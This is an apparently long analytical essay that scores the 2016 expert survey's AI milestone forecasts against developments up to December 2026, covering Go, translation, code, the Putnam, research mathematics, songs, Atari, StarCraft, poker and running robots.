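The mistaken date of 2015 comes from the conferences held that year, from which the organisers took their list of names. The survey took place in 2016. The mistake matters because it removes the clue that something is wrong. Nobody in May 2016 would have forecast that a machine would first beat a top Go player in 2027, since one had done so in March, but the same forecast looks believable when it is dated to 2015.

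The origin of 2027 is less certain. The combined estimate for Go gives 2034 and the fixed-probability median gives 2024, neither of which is close. The abstract of the paper's May 2018 version does give 2027, but for driving a truck, and the 11.4-year estimate for a top-40 song also falls in that year. A journalist may have taken the date from the wrong entry, but this is a guess, and an earlier version of the paper or its chart could have misled people in some other way.

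The survey contains no evidence of how well experts foresaw AlphaGo, because everyone who took part already knew the result. The 2027 figure, whatever its origin, therefore isn't a fourth example of the mistake in the forecasts by Coulom, Hut and Bostrom.

### Has a program met the condition?

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind revealed in October 2017, seems at first to have done this. Fortune (2017) reported that it started with only the rules and learned without any human games. It beat an older AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. The World Economic Forum (2017) gave its Elo rating after three days of training as more than 4,000, compared with about 3,700 for Ke Jie. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 300-point lead should win about 85 per cent of games. An expanded version reached almost 5,200 after 40 days.

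But AlphaGo Zero replaced human games with games against itself, which also count under the note to the survey question. DeepMind reported 4.9 million games for the three-day run and 29 million for the 40-day run. The shorter run used about a twentieth of the survey's estimate for AlphaGo, a large improvement in a year and a half, but still almost a hundred times the 50,000 games the question allowed.

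AlphaGo Zero was stronger than it needed to be, so it could have stopped training earlier. But to stay within 50,000 games, it would have had to reach Ke Jie's level in the first 44 minutes of its three days of training, assuming it played at a steady rate. KataGo, a later open-source program designed to learn with much less computing power, still trained on about four million games in its main 2019 run.

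Nobody seems to have publicly shown a program that beats the best players after training on about 50,000 games, so the milestone is best treated as open in late 2026. This doesn't prove that it is infeasible, because once programs had far surpassed human players, laboratories had little to gain from repeating the feat with fewer games, especially when a computer can easily generate more. The survey question was about what a well-resourced laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, and perhaps none has seriously tried.

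### Which games count

Whether a future program has met the milestone will depend on how the judge counts games, and the survey's wording is somewhat ambiguous. The hardest games to classify are those a program simulates during its search. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 games before each of its moves and makes 100 moves in a game. By the end of its first real game, it has simulated 100,000 games, twice as many as Lee Sedol played in his life.

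The survey's limit applies only to training, so it excludes games that a program simulates just to choose its next move. The program discards these games afterwards and doesn't play later games any better because of them. Counting them would make the milestone nearly impossible for any program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, even one that had learned nothing. It would also be unfair, because Lee Sedol's 50,000 games don't include the continuations he has read out in his head.

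The distinction is harder to apply while a program is learning. AlphaGo Zero trained its network to prefer the moves that its search had favoured, so the search had a lasting effect, and one could argue that every continuation it examined should count. It still seems most consistent to count only the complete games a program learns from, and not the branches it explores while choosing moves in those games. Human players also try out variations when they study a game, and the survey's figure for AlphaGo refers to games it played against itself.

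This rule should also count any simulated game that a program plays from the opening to the end and learns from. Otherwise, a program could play 50,000 official games, then learn from millions more in a simulator. Because Go has simple, fixed rules, a full simulated game is the same as a game of self-play, whatever the programmers call it.

It is also unclear how to count games played by other people. AlphaGo trained on 30 million expert moves, or about 150,000 games at 200 moves per game. On a literal reading, it had therefore used three times the allowance before it began to play against itself. But top professionals also study many games by others, and the estimate of 50,000 includes only games that Lee played. To treat both sides alike, a judge would have to leave some of the games the program studied out of its total, and the survey doesn't specify how many. It also sets no limit on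 other kinds of instruction, such as books about Go strategy.

None of these choices would bring AlphaGo Zero or KataGo under the limit, since both learned from millions of complete games against themselves. The choices would matter for a program whose number of training games was within a few multiples of the limit.

The milestone has not been reached, so its signed error depends on which version of the question the scorer uses. It is already about two years late by the fixed-probability median, but it could still come early by the combined estimate, which is 2034. A scorer can also compare the two groups by Brier score at the ten-year mark in mid-2026. The people who named probabilities gave the milestone a 10 per cent chance by then, for a squared difference of 0.01. The curve fitted to the other group's medians gives about 60 per cent, for a squared difference of 0.36, which is worse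 than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent.

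## What became of the 2016 language, coding, mathematics and music milestones

Eleven items in the 2016 survey, including Go with limited training, involve a game or a robot. A system needs only a computer to attempt the other 21, which cover language, images, sound, code, mathematics, music and fiction. The median forecast dates for thirteen of these 21 had passed by December 2026.

Levermore judged every item as of February 2023. Alexander did the same later that year in *Through a Glass Darkly* and gave a year for each arrival. Their published verdicts on these 21 items differ only over the history essay. But Alexander commented on Levermore's post and the two debated several hard cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges would be.

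The table gives verdicts as of December 2026. They are based on the full wording in the paper by Grace and colleagues, which is often stricter than the short labels scorers use. For example, Levermore's list calls one item "Generate video from a photograph", but the full wording describes building a 3D model from a short video. An item counts as about on time if it arrived within two years of its median date, and as open if nobody seems to have publicly met its full wording. The forecasts are the paper's combined estimates, except for grouping unseen objects, where the table uses the fixed-probability median.

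| Item | Median forecast, in years from mid-2016 | First credible demonstration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | 16.6 (early 2033) | none | open |
| Translate speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films | 10 (mid-2026) | none | open, half a year past its date |
| Translate as well as an unskilled bilingual | 8 (mid-2024) | language models, after February 2023 | probably about on time |
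| Telephone banking | 8.2 (mid-2024) | none with a public comparison | late, over two years past its date |
| Group images of unseen objects into classes | 4.5 (late 2020) | 2021, by Alexander's dating | about on time |
| Recognise an object after one labelled image | 9.4 (late 2025) | none compared with people | open, a year past its date |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 11.6 (early 2028) | 2021, by Alexander's dating | early, by six years or more |
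| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 7.8 (early 2024) | Whisper, September 2022 | about on time |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 9 (mid-2025) | none with expert listeners | open, over a year past its date |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 6.2 (mid-2022) | 2020 or 2022, on loose readings | disputed |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 (mid-2024) | Codex, 2021 | early by three years, disputed |
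| Answer factoid questions from the internet | 7.2 (mid-2023) | chatbots, late 2022 to early 2023 | about on time |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 9.8 (early 2026) | chatbots, late 2022 to early 2023 | early by three years |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 10 (mid-2026) | ChatGPT, November 2022 | early by three and a half years |
| High-school history essay | 9.6 (early 2026) | Bing's chatbot, February 2023 | early by three years |
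| Putnam competition | 33.8 (early 2050) | AxiomProver, December 2025 | early by 24 years |
| Publishable mathematics research | 43.4 (late 2059) | OpenAI's models, August to October 2026 | disputed; early by 33 years if it counts |
| Song for the US Top 40 | 11.4 (late 2027) | AI songs on smaller US charts, 2025 | disputed |
| Song that passes for a chosen artist's | 10.8 (early 2027) | none without a human writer and singer | open |
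| *New York Times* best-seller | 33 (mid-2049) | none | open |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 14.8 (early 2031) | none | open |

### Code that the model has seen before

The Python item requires concise, efficient and readable code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. OpenAI's Codex, a language model trained on public code, could do this in 2021. But in the survey's description, the system is also "given only" a specification of a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort. Codex had seen many copies of quicksort during training, so it hardly needed to work out the algorithm from examples.

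Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives with the task, after training. He pointed to the StarCraft item, where the program must play from a video of the screen but may surely train on other material. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts at first read the conditions as ruling out language models for this item and the one on sorting long lists.

The survey's wording gives the strict reading some support. The item on recognising an object from one image allows the system to train on images of other objects, but the Python item has no such allowance. A note under the sorting item mentions an experimental network that had learned from stack traces, which are step-by-step records of a running program. The organisers probably had a similar system in mind for Python, one that infers an algorithm from examples of it running. Nobody has had much reason to build one since language models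 began writing code. But a respondent who spent a few seconds on "Python code for simple algorithms" probably pictured a machine that writes working code, and "three years early" is fair for that ability.

The case that the sorting milestone has been met is weaker, because neither of the proposed examples shows a network discovering for itself how to sort. The system had to learn to sort lists much longer than any in its training data, without being given the form of the solution. Levermore accepted a method that sorted up to a billion numbers, on average 3.38 times as fast as a standard routine. It trains a model to predict roughly where each number belongs in the finished list, but engineers designed the procedure around that model, so they supplied a good part of the solution's form. Alexander dated the arrival to 2022 and seems to have credited ChatGPT, whose training data included many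 sorting programs.

### The essay that two scorers judged differently

The essay milestone requires a system to write an essay on a question such as how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. The essay must earn high grades in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. Levermore marked the milestone as not reached, which surprised Alexander, who saw writing such essays as an obvious use of ChatGPT.

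Levermore looked for an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and thought that someone would have publicised one by then. Instead he found a teacher who had graded two of its history essays at 9 out of 20 or lower. Alexander then pointed him to examples from Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on a stronger model. Levermore agreed that these passed, but kept his verdict because Bing's chatbot had come out a few weeks after his cut-off.

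Alexander was impressed that the experts had named 2023 for the essay milestone, exactly the right year. That date is the median of the respondents who named years. Those who named probabilities clearly underestimated progress, giving the milestone only a 25 per cent chance by mid-2026. The combined estimate is early 2026, three years after the milestone was reached.

The clause about plagiarism has also become ambiguous. In 2016 it meant software that searches for passages copied from existing texts, which a language model's essay will usually pass because its sentences are new. Schools now also use programs that try to recognise machine-written text. If those count, the result could change from month to month, depending on whether the models or the detectors are ahead. In a university teaching guide, Swetnam calls the detectors unreliable and warns that they often wrongly flag people's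 own work, particularly that of non-native speakers of English. Respondents in 2016 are very unlikely to have had such a test in mind.

### Speech, translation and the bank

OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022 and described its accuracy on English as approaching human level. OpenAI compared it with professional transcribers, while the survey asked only for the level of a typical person. Alexander had planned to mark the milestone as not reached because he remembered the survey asking for the level of the best transcribers, but he changed his mind when Levermore quoted the wording. The case is weakest for speech with noise and varied accents. One reader who tried Whisper on a noisy recording with several accents thought it did worse than a typical listener, although it had handled clear speech very well. Even if Whisper does not count, the median forecast of early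 2024 leaves room for a better system to arrive about on time.

The translation milestone requires a machine to translate as well as someone who speaks both languages but has no training as a translator. It must do so for most types of text and most popular languages, including hard ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic, so impressive results in one language pair aren't enough. In March 2018, for example, Microsoft claimed to have matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news. Other researchers soon found that judges preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents instead of separate sentences.

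The two scorers had little evidence in 2023. Alexander was ready to accept the item as reached after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore asked two bilingual friends and a third who had taken a university module in translation, and all three thought they translated web pages better than the machines did. Both scorers marked the item as not reached, though Alexander said he was least sure of this verdict. Language models have improved greatly since then, and it would be surprising if the best ones still fell short of an untrained bilingual in the popular languages. If they reached that level at any time between February 2023 and mid-2026, the forecast was right to within two years.

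It is harder to tell whether the telephone banking milestone has been met, because the machine must match human operators even on one-off requests, such as helping a caller who can't follow part of the bank's website. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer chats, and that customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents. These were the company's own claims and covered only typed chats. In 2025 Klarna began hiring people again because quality had suffered. A closer test is the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in 2025 that a voice bot would let it cut 45 call-centre jobs, then apologised and reversed the decision that August.

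These reversals concern products that two companies chose to deploy. One of the best-resourced laboratories might well have built something better within a year, and the item would then count as reached under the survey's definition of feasible. But no bank or laboratory seems to have published a fair comparison on real calls, and by December 2026 the median date had passed more than two years earlier.

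### Questions, and items that nobody has properly tested

Three items concern answering questions in ordinary language: factoid questions, such as how many lizard species live in Great Britain; open-ended factual questions, such as what it means when the lights dim as the microwave starts; and questions without a definite answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct. Alexander dates all three to 2022 and credits ChatGPT. However, the first two require the system to find its answers on the internet, which ChatGPT couldn't do when it came out. OpenAI's earlier WebGPT could, and in tests the company published in December 2021, people preferred its answers to those of human researchers 56 per cent of the time. Chatbots with web search reached the public in early 2023, so a strict reading of the first two items moves their dates by only a few months.

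A second group of items has gone untested because researchers lost interest in the exact task. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model had learned to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person given the same materials, which included a grammar book written in English. The survey's Rosetta Stone item allows only one document in both languages and compares the system with a team of experts. The film item requires a system to learn a language from subtitled films alone, and a laboratory that wants to translate a new language has easier ways to do it.

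The items on recognising an object from one picture and on reading aloud remain unresolved mainly because the required human judgments are missing. Current systems do both tasks well enough for many uses, but the first item requires a comparison with a typical person across varied real scenes, and the second asks whether an expert listener, not just an ordinary one, can tell the recording from a voice actor's. Both median dates have passed, so a scorer who insists on these tests will call the forecasts too optimistic, while one who relies on a general impression of current systems will probably call them about right.

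### Songs and best-sellers

The pop-song milestone requires a system to produce a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" as a complete audio file. Since 2024, services such as Suno and Udio have turned short text prompts into whole songs with vocals, and some of these songs have charted. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country download sales, where a few thousand sales can be enough for the top spot. The same autumn, a song by Xania Monet, an AI singer, entered Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart at number 30. The US Top 40 usually means the first 40 places of the Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio and sales for all kinds of music and is much harder to enter.

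The wording, though, requires only that a song be good enough for the Top 40, not that it chart. Most songs that are good enough never get there, because their writers have no famous singer, record label or promotion. A machine-made song could therefore meet the condition and sell almost nothing. A song could also chart without being good enough, because people are curious about AI. The fairest test would be to release machine-made songs under an established singer's name with the usual promotion, but sales would change once the public knew about the experiment.

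The other difficulty is human help. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes Xania Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to set them to music and sing them. A system that composes a complete song would have to write the words as well. Having a person choose the best of many generated songs seems less of a problem, since record companies also choose among songs by human writers. The median forecast is late 2027, so the milestone can't be late yet. If the songs of 2025 were good enough, it arrived about two years early.

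Imitating a particular artist is a stricter task, because experienced listeners must be unable to tell the result from a new song by, say, Taylor Swift. Software did only part of the work on "Heart on My Sleeve", which appeared in April 2023. An anonymous person wrote and performed the song, and software changed the voice to sound like Drake and the Weeknd. The result convinced many people before streaming services removed it.

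The best-seller milestone requires a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* list. As with songs, the list measures sales, which depend heavily on the author's name and the publisher's effort. Apparently, no book openly credited to a machine has reached it. Authors may use language models without telling anyone, so a best-seller with long machine-written passages could already exist, but it would not settle whether the milestone had been met if the author had planned the plot and revised the text. The median forecast is 2049. Finding out sooner would require editors to judge manuscripts without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them.

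### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America, with twelve problems worth ten points each, split over two three-hour sessions. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students took part on 6 December 2025. The median score was 2 out of 120 and the top score was 110. To meet the survey's milestone, a machine must match the best entrants, which the combined forecast put in early 2050.

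Axiom, a start-up, ran its program AxiomProver on the problems the same day. The program writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom reported in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that an official proctor sent it the problems after each session had begun, and that AxiomProver had solved eight by the end of the exam. It solved the other four over the following days. One of them took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines of Lean, although people can sketch the same argument in a couple of paragraphs. Nearly all of Axiom's own mathematicians had failed to solve another.

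Axiom published the proofs, so outsiders can check them. Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, noted that the company also claims to have run them through SafeVerify, a tool that guards against proofs that trick the checker. The only evidence for the timing is Axiom's own account. The eight problems the program solved within the exam's six hours would have earned 80 points, far above the average of about 10 but below the best student's 110. It solved the rest over the next few days, which would have brought its score to the full 120.

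Other systems soon matched the full score. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes an agent built on general-purpose models that solved all twelve problems, using formal versions prepared by another team. It took between 30 minutes and 34 hours per problem, and nine of the twelve took less than three hours, the length of a session. *LEAP* (2026) reports solving all twelve in a combined 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver and 3,889 for Numina's agent. A student has 360 minutes and must work on the problems one at a time, while a company can run them in parallel on many computers. The survey's wording doesn't mention a time limit, and a forecast that is off by 24 years is too late under any reasonable way of counting the time.

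The 2025 contest result also can't be explained by easy problems. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces a ranking of systems on 672 older Putnam problems, in which the leader had solved 668 by January 2026 at an average cost of $68. Several systems from 2025 had solved fewer than 50. But models may have trained on solutions to the older problems, which are on the internet, so the new problems of December 2025 are better evidence.

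At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest for school pupils, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level in 2024, as *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) recounts. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in 2025. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to grade its own. ByteDance's system solved five of the six Olympiad problems, one of them with a separate geometry program, and then eleven of the twelve Putnam problems within nine hours, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025).

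### Research mathematics: what outsiders have checked

The survey's hardest mathematical item is a system that "routinely and autonomously" comes up with and proves theorems publishable in the top journals. An open research problem may have no solution that anyone can reach, and experts can take months to judge an attempt, whereas contest problems have known, fairly short solutions.

Companies' announcements have sometimes been badly wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. As SoylentNews reported, the model had found existing papers that the person who runs a website of Erdős problems hadn't known about. OpenAI's staff withdrew the claim.

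Later results had better support. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* credits AxiomProver with solving Fel's conjecture, an open question in algebra, and with checking the solution in Lean. An OpenAI model disproved a long-standing belief about the unit distance problem, in which Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results from an early version of the company's Astra model, each with a Lean proof.

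On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. The proof came with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two and found that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution and that the paper describes a different one. Lean guarantees only that a conclusion follows from what someone typed into it. A person still has to confirm that the typed statement is the original problem and that the paper gives the same proof.

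The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent, or roughly 156, have a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The rest depend on the company's own checks and on whatever experts have managed to read. A company representative said that about half the results had been released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

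Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after finding a wrong sign that invalidated one argument and two papers that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research at this level. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain serious errors.

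Three further claims made on 26 October have been checked to different degrees. OpenAI published a proof that settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain logic puzzles. Two of the people who proposed that hypothesis are examining the disproof, but Smartmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports their warning that taking part doesn't certify the result. The third claim is a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, which OpenAI has shown only to a committee of five physicists, so for now it rests on the company's word.

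### Routinely, autonomously, and in top journals

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9 per cent. Only about 4 per cent of the problems led to a published result with a Lean proof. These rates seem low for routine success, but the model may have solved more problems, because the company released only results that it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Human mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try. If "routinely" refers to steady output, a model that produces hundreds of results, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing for each, comes close to qualifying, provided that most of the results survive checking. The earlier announcements are weaker evidence of this because, as Willison (2026) noted when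 the ten results came out in August, OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had attempted without getting a solution.

How autonomously the models worked is harder to judge. For the August results, people and the model prepared the manuscripts together. For the October release, OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't see how much guidance went into the others. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies. Drawing on published work is a lesser objection, because every mathematician does it. Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, but one of the earlier authors still called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

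The survey required the theorems to be publishable, and journal peer review is too slow for many of the October papers to have passed it by December. Several of the claimed results would be important enough. Leech and colleagues put at least three at the level of the Fields Medal, the highest honour for young mathematicians, and the collection catalogued in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. But in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee quotes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". An editor could ask a human author to rewrite a correct but unreadable proof, but a system that needs a person to do the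 rewriting is not quite producing publishable work on its own.

The condition about generating the theorems has the least evidence. Most of the famous results answer questions that people had posed, sometimes decades earlier. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the October problems itself, because they are too specialised, or too contrary to what experts believed, for OpenAI's staff to have thought of them. Infobae reports that the company didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked. The partial results also hint that the model generated some theorems, because proving a special case requires choosing which case to prove, and the model may have made that choice.

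On a strict reading, the item is therefore still open, mainly because of this last condition and because outsiders have confirmed so few of the results. But the median forecast of 2059 looks much too late. It would be right only if machines took another 33 years to learn to choose good theorems and write them up clearly.

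## What became of the 2016 game and robot milestones

In language and mathematics, the milestones that the survey misjudged most arrived years or decades early. The most overdue milestones involve games and robots. Researchers expected a program to beat the best human players at Angry Birds before anything else on the list happened, but more than seven years after the median forecast date, no program seems to have done it.

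There are ten game and robot items besides Go with limited training. In 2023 Levermore and Alexander both accepted only two of them, winning at poker and explaining a machine's moves. The table gives verdicts as of December 2026, under the same rules as for the language and mathematics items. The last row is an occupation, which the survey covered separately from the 32 milestones.

| Item | Median forecast, in years from mid-2016 | First credible demonstration | Verdict |
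|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, on new levels | 3 (mid-2019) | none | open, over seven years past its date |
| World Series of Poker | 3.6 (start of 2020) | Pluribus, July 2019 | about on time |
| StarCraft II, from a video of the screen | 6 (mid-2022) | none; AlphaStar came closest, in 2019 | open, over four years past its date |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 (early 2023) | none with so little play | open, almost four years past its date |
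| All Atari games | 8.8 (early 2025) | Agent57, March 2020 | early by five years, disputed |
| Explain a machine's moves to a layman | 10.2 (mid-2026) | ChatGPT, November 2022, on a loose reading | disputed; early by over three years if it counts |
| Novice play at a random new game | 12.4 (late 2028) | none | open, not yet due |
| Fold laundry at a shop worker's speed | 5.6 (early 2022) | none timed against shop staff | open, almost five years past its date |
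| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 (late 2024) | none | open, two years past its date |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km | 11.8 (early 2028) | Honor's Lightning, April 2026 | about on time, early by just under two years |
| Truck driving (occupation) | about 11 (2027) | none for the whole job | open, not yet due |

### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, a player uses a catapult to fire birds at pigs sheltering among blocks, trying to destroy the pigs with as few birds as possible. The survey's milestone comes from a yearly contest at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), where programs play levels they haven't seen before, competing first with one another and then with people.

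A search like AlphaGo's is of little use in Angry Birds, because a program can't predict the results of its shots as a Go program can work out exactly how the board will look after any move. The program has no data on how heavy or slippery each block is, and a tiny change in the angle of a shot can decide whether a tower falls. Jochen Renz, who organised an early contest in Sydney, made the same comparison with chess, saying in The Leader's *In the wild world of Angry Birds, man triumphs over machine* that in Angry Birds "you have no idea what will happen". Teams had five weeks to write their programs for that contest, and the humans won.

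People kept beating programs at Angry Birds. Sebastian Rudolph was the best human player in 2017, and TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* (2017) reported that people remained undefeated. A year later, the program Eagle's Wing beat BamBirds, by a student team at Bamberg, in the final between programs. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* (2018) described the coming match against the best human player as "even tougher". BamBirds won the 2019 contest, about two months after the median forecast date, but the university's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!* (2019) said it would "still take some time" to beat human champions.

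In the last contest before 2022, BamBirds lost the final to Agent X, according to the university's *BamBirds are vice champions*. Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University had built Agent X by correcting a weakness he found in BamBirds, whose code was public. So programs were still improving, but there seems to be no report of one beating the best human players, then or since.

Respondents who named years gave this milestone a 10 per cent chance of success by mid-2018, 50 per cent by mid-2020 and 90 per cent by mid-2022. When Alexander checked all 32 milestones in 2023, this was the only one that had fallen outside the experts' 90 per cent range.

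### Poker and StarCraft

The World Series of Poker is a yearly series of tournaments in Las Vegas. Thousands of people enter its Main Event, and amateurs on a lucky run have won it. The survey's milestone was a program that plays "well enough to win", which must mean something like the level of the best professionals, because otherwise a mediocre program would qualify.

Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University presented such a program, Pluribus, in July 2019. It learned no-limit Texas hold'em, the game played at the Main Event, by playing against copies of itself. After each hand, it calculated what its other options would have earned and became more likely to choose the better ones in future. During real games, it also searched a few moves ahead, considering several ways its opponents might continue.

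In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13. It won about five big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands, a good rate against strong opponents. The margin was about twice its standard error, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. In another test, five copies of Pluribus beat Chris Ferguson, the 2000 Main Event winner.

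Unlike in a tournament, every player in the test began each hand with the same number of chips. In a tournament, the forced bets keep rising, some players have far more chips than others, and anyone who runs out is eliminated. Nobody seems to have tested Pluribus publicly under those conditions. According to Alexander, all three judges still accepted it, which seems fair for a milestone about how well a program plays. The milestone arrived about half a year before the median date.

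StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and can see only the parts of the map near their own units. To meet the survey's milestone, a program had to win at least half of its games against the best players, using only a video of the screen. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. If that counts as reaching the milestone, the forecast date was three and a half years too late.

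But AlphaStar received a list of the visible units and their positions from the game instead of watching the screen. In its first five games against MaNa, it could take in all of those units at once, while a person has to move the view around the map. MaNa then won a game against a version that had to move its view. In October 2019 DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a newer AlphaStar, with a limited view and a cap on how fast it could act, ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the European server. The best professionals were still ahead of it, and it still received lists of units instead of video.

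AlphaStar missed two conditions: playing from video and playing at the level of the best players. DeepMind didn't later meet either, and no other laboratory seems to have. Under its full wording, the milestone is over four years late, although most people who read the headlines in 2019 probably thought a machine had already won.

### Atari games and games nobody has practised

Researchers test learning programs on games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, because the games are varied and easy to run. One survey item required a system to outperform professional game testers "on all Atari games" without game-specific knowledge. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had scored above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual research set.

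Earlier programs had failed at a few of these games for two main reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, a player has to explore for a long time before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from its score has nothing to learn from. In Skiing and Solaris, the consequences of a move may appear only much later. Agent57 received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and learned a range of strategies, from ones that explored heavily to ones that only pursued points. Another part of the program learned which strategy to use at each stage of training.

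Agent57 seems to meet the item five years early, yet both scorers marked the item as not reached in 2023. Alexander may have done so because he labelled it as beating the best human Atari players. In many of these games, dedicated players have set records far above the scores of professional testers. The benchmark score, however, came from a tester who had practised each game for about two hours, which fits the survey's wording well.

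A better objection is that the research set contains only 57 of the several hundred games sold for the Atari. If "all" is read literally, nobody has met the milestone. But the survey's note referred to an earlier DeepMind program's results on the research set, so "all" most likely meant the games in that set.

The other Atari item requires a program to outperform human novices on half of the games after only 20 minutes of play. In 2016 the standard program needed hundreds of hours per game. By late 2021 a program called EfficientZero had matched or beaten the tester's score on about half of a set of 26 games after just under two hours of play on each, which is still between five and six times the limit.

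The survey's item may be easier than EfficientZero's test because a novice scores less than a professional tester and the wording doesn't clearly forbid practice on other games. On the other hand, researchers chose the 26 games partly because programs could make some progress on them with little play. Two hours has since become the usual limit in this research, so laboratories have little reason to publish results for 20 minutes. A current program might pass, but nobody seems to have shown one that does.

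The novice play milestone requires a system to play a randomly chosen computer game, possibly a difficult one, about as well as a beginner after less than ten minutes with it. The system may train on other games beforehand. In November 2025 DeepMind presented SIMA 2, which follows instructions in 3D games, including some it had not trained on. DeepMind measured how many set tasks it completed, such as gathering a resource, and did not compare its overall play with a novice's after ten minutes. The median forecast for this milestone is late 2028, so it isn't overdue.

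### Explaining a machine's moves

Both scorers counted this milestone as met, and Alexander dates it to 2022. A language model can explain in two or three sentences why a chess program moved its knight, well enough to satisfy a beginner. If that is enough to meet the milestone, it arrived more than three years before the median date.

The milestone requires an explanation that "feels concise and complete to a layman", for any computer game that a machine can play well. The word "feels" makes the test easier than it may sound, because a layman often can't tell a true explanation from a plausible one. For example, a chess program may choose a move after examining millions of positions. A language model given only the board and the move has no access to that search, so it may give a reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

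Grace and colleagues called the item "Explain Own Actions in Games", which suggests they meant a machine that gives its own reasons. ChatGPT did not do this in 2022, since it was usually explaining another program's moves. The phrase "any computer game" also makes the milestone harder to meet, because a model can borrow from the many books and articles that explain chess moves, but few people have written about the moves in an obscure video game. Whether the milestone has been met depends on whether the explanation has to be true, and a respondent who had a few seconds to read the question could easily have taken it either way.

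### The robot that outran the record

The survey required a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. That still looked remote in April 2025, a year before a robot was fast enough. That month, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished, as Mukherjee (2026) recounted in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, including stops for three battery changes. At that average speed, 5 km would take 38 minutes, about three times as long as the best human runners need.

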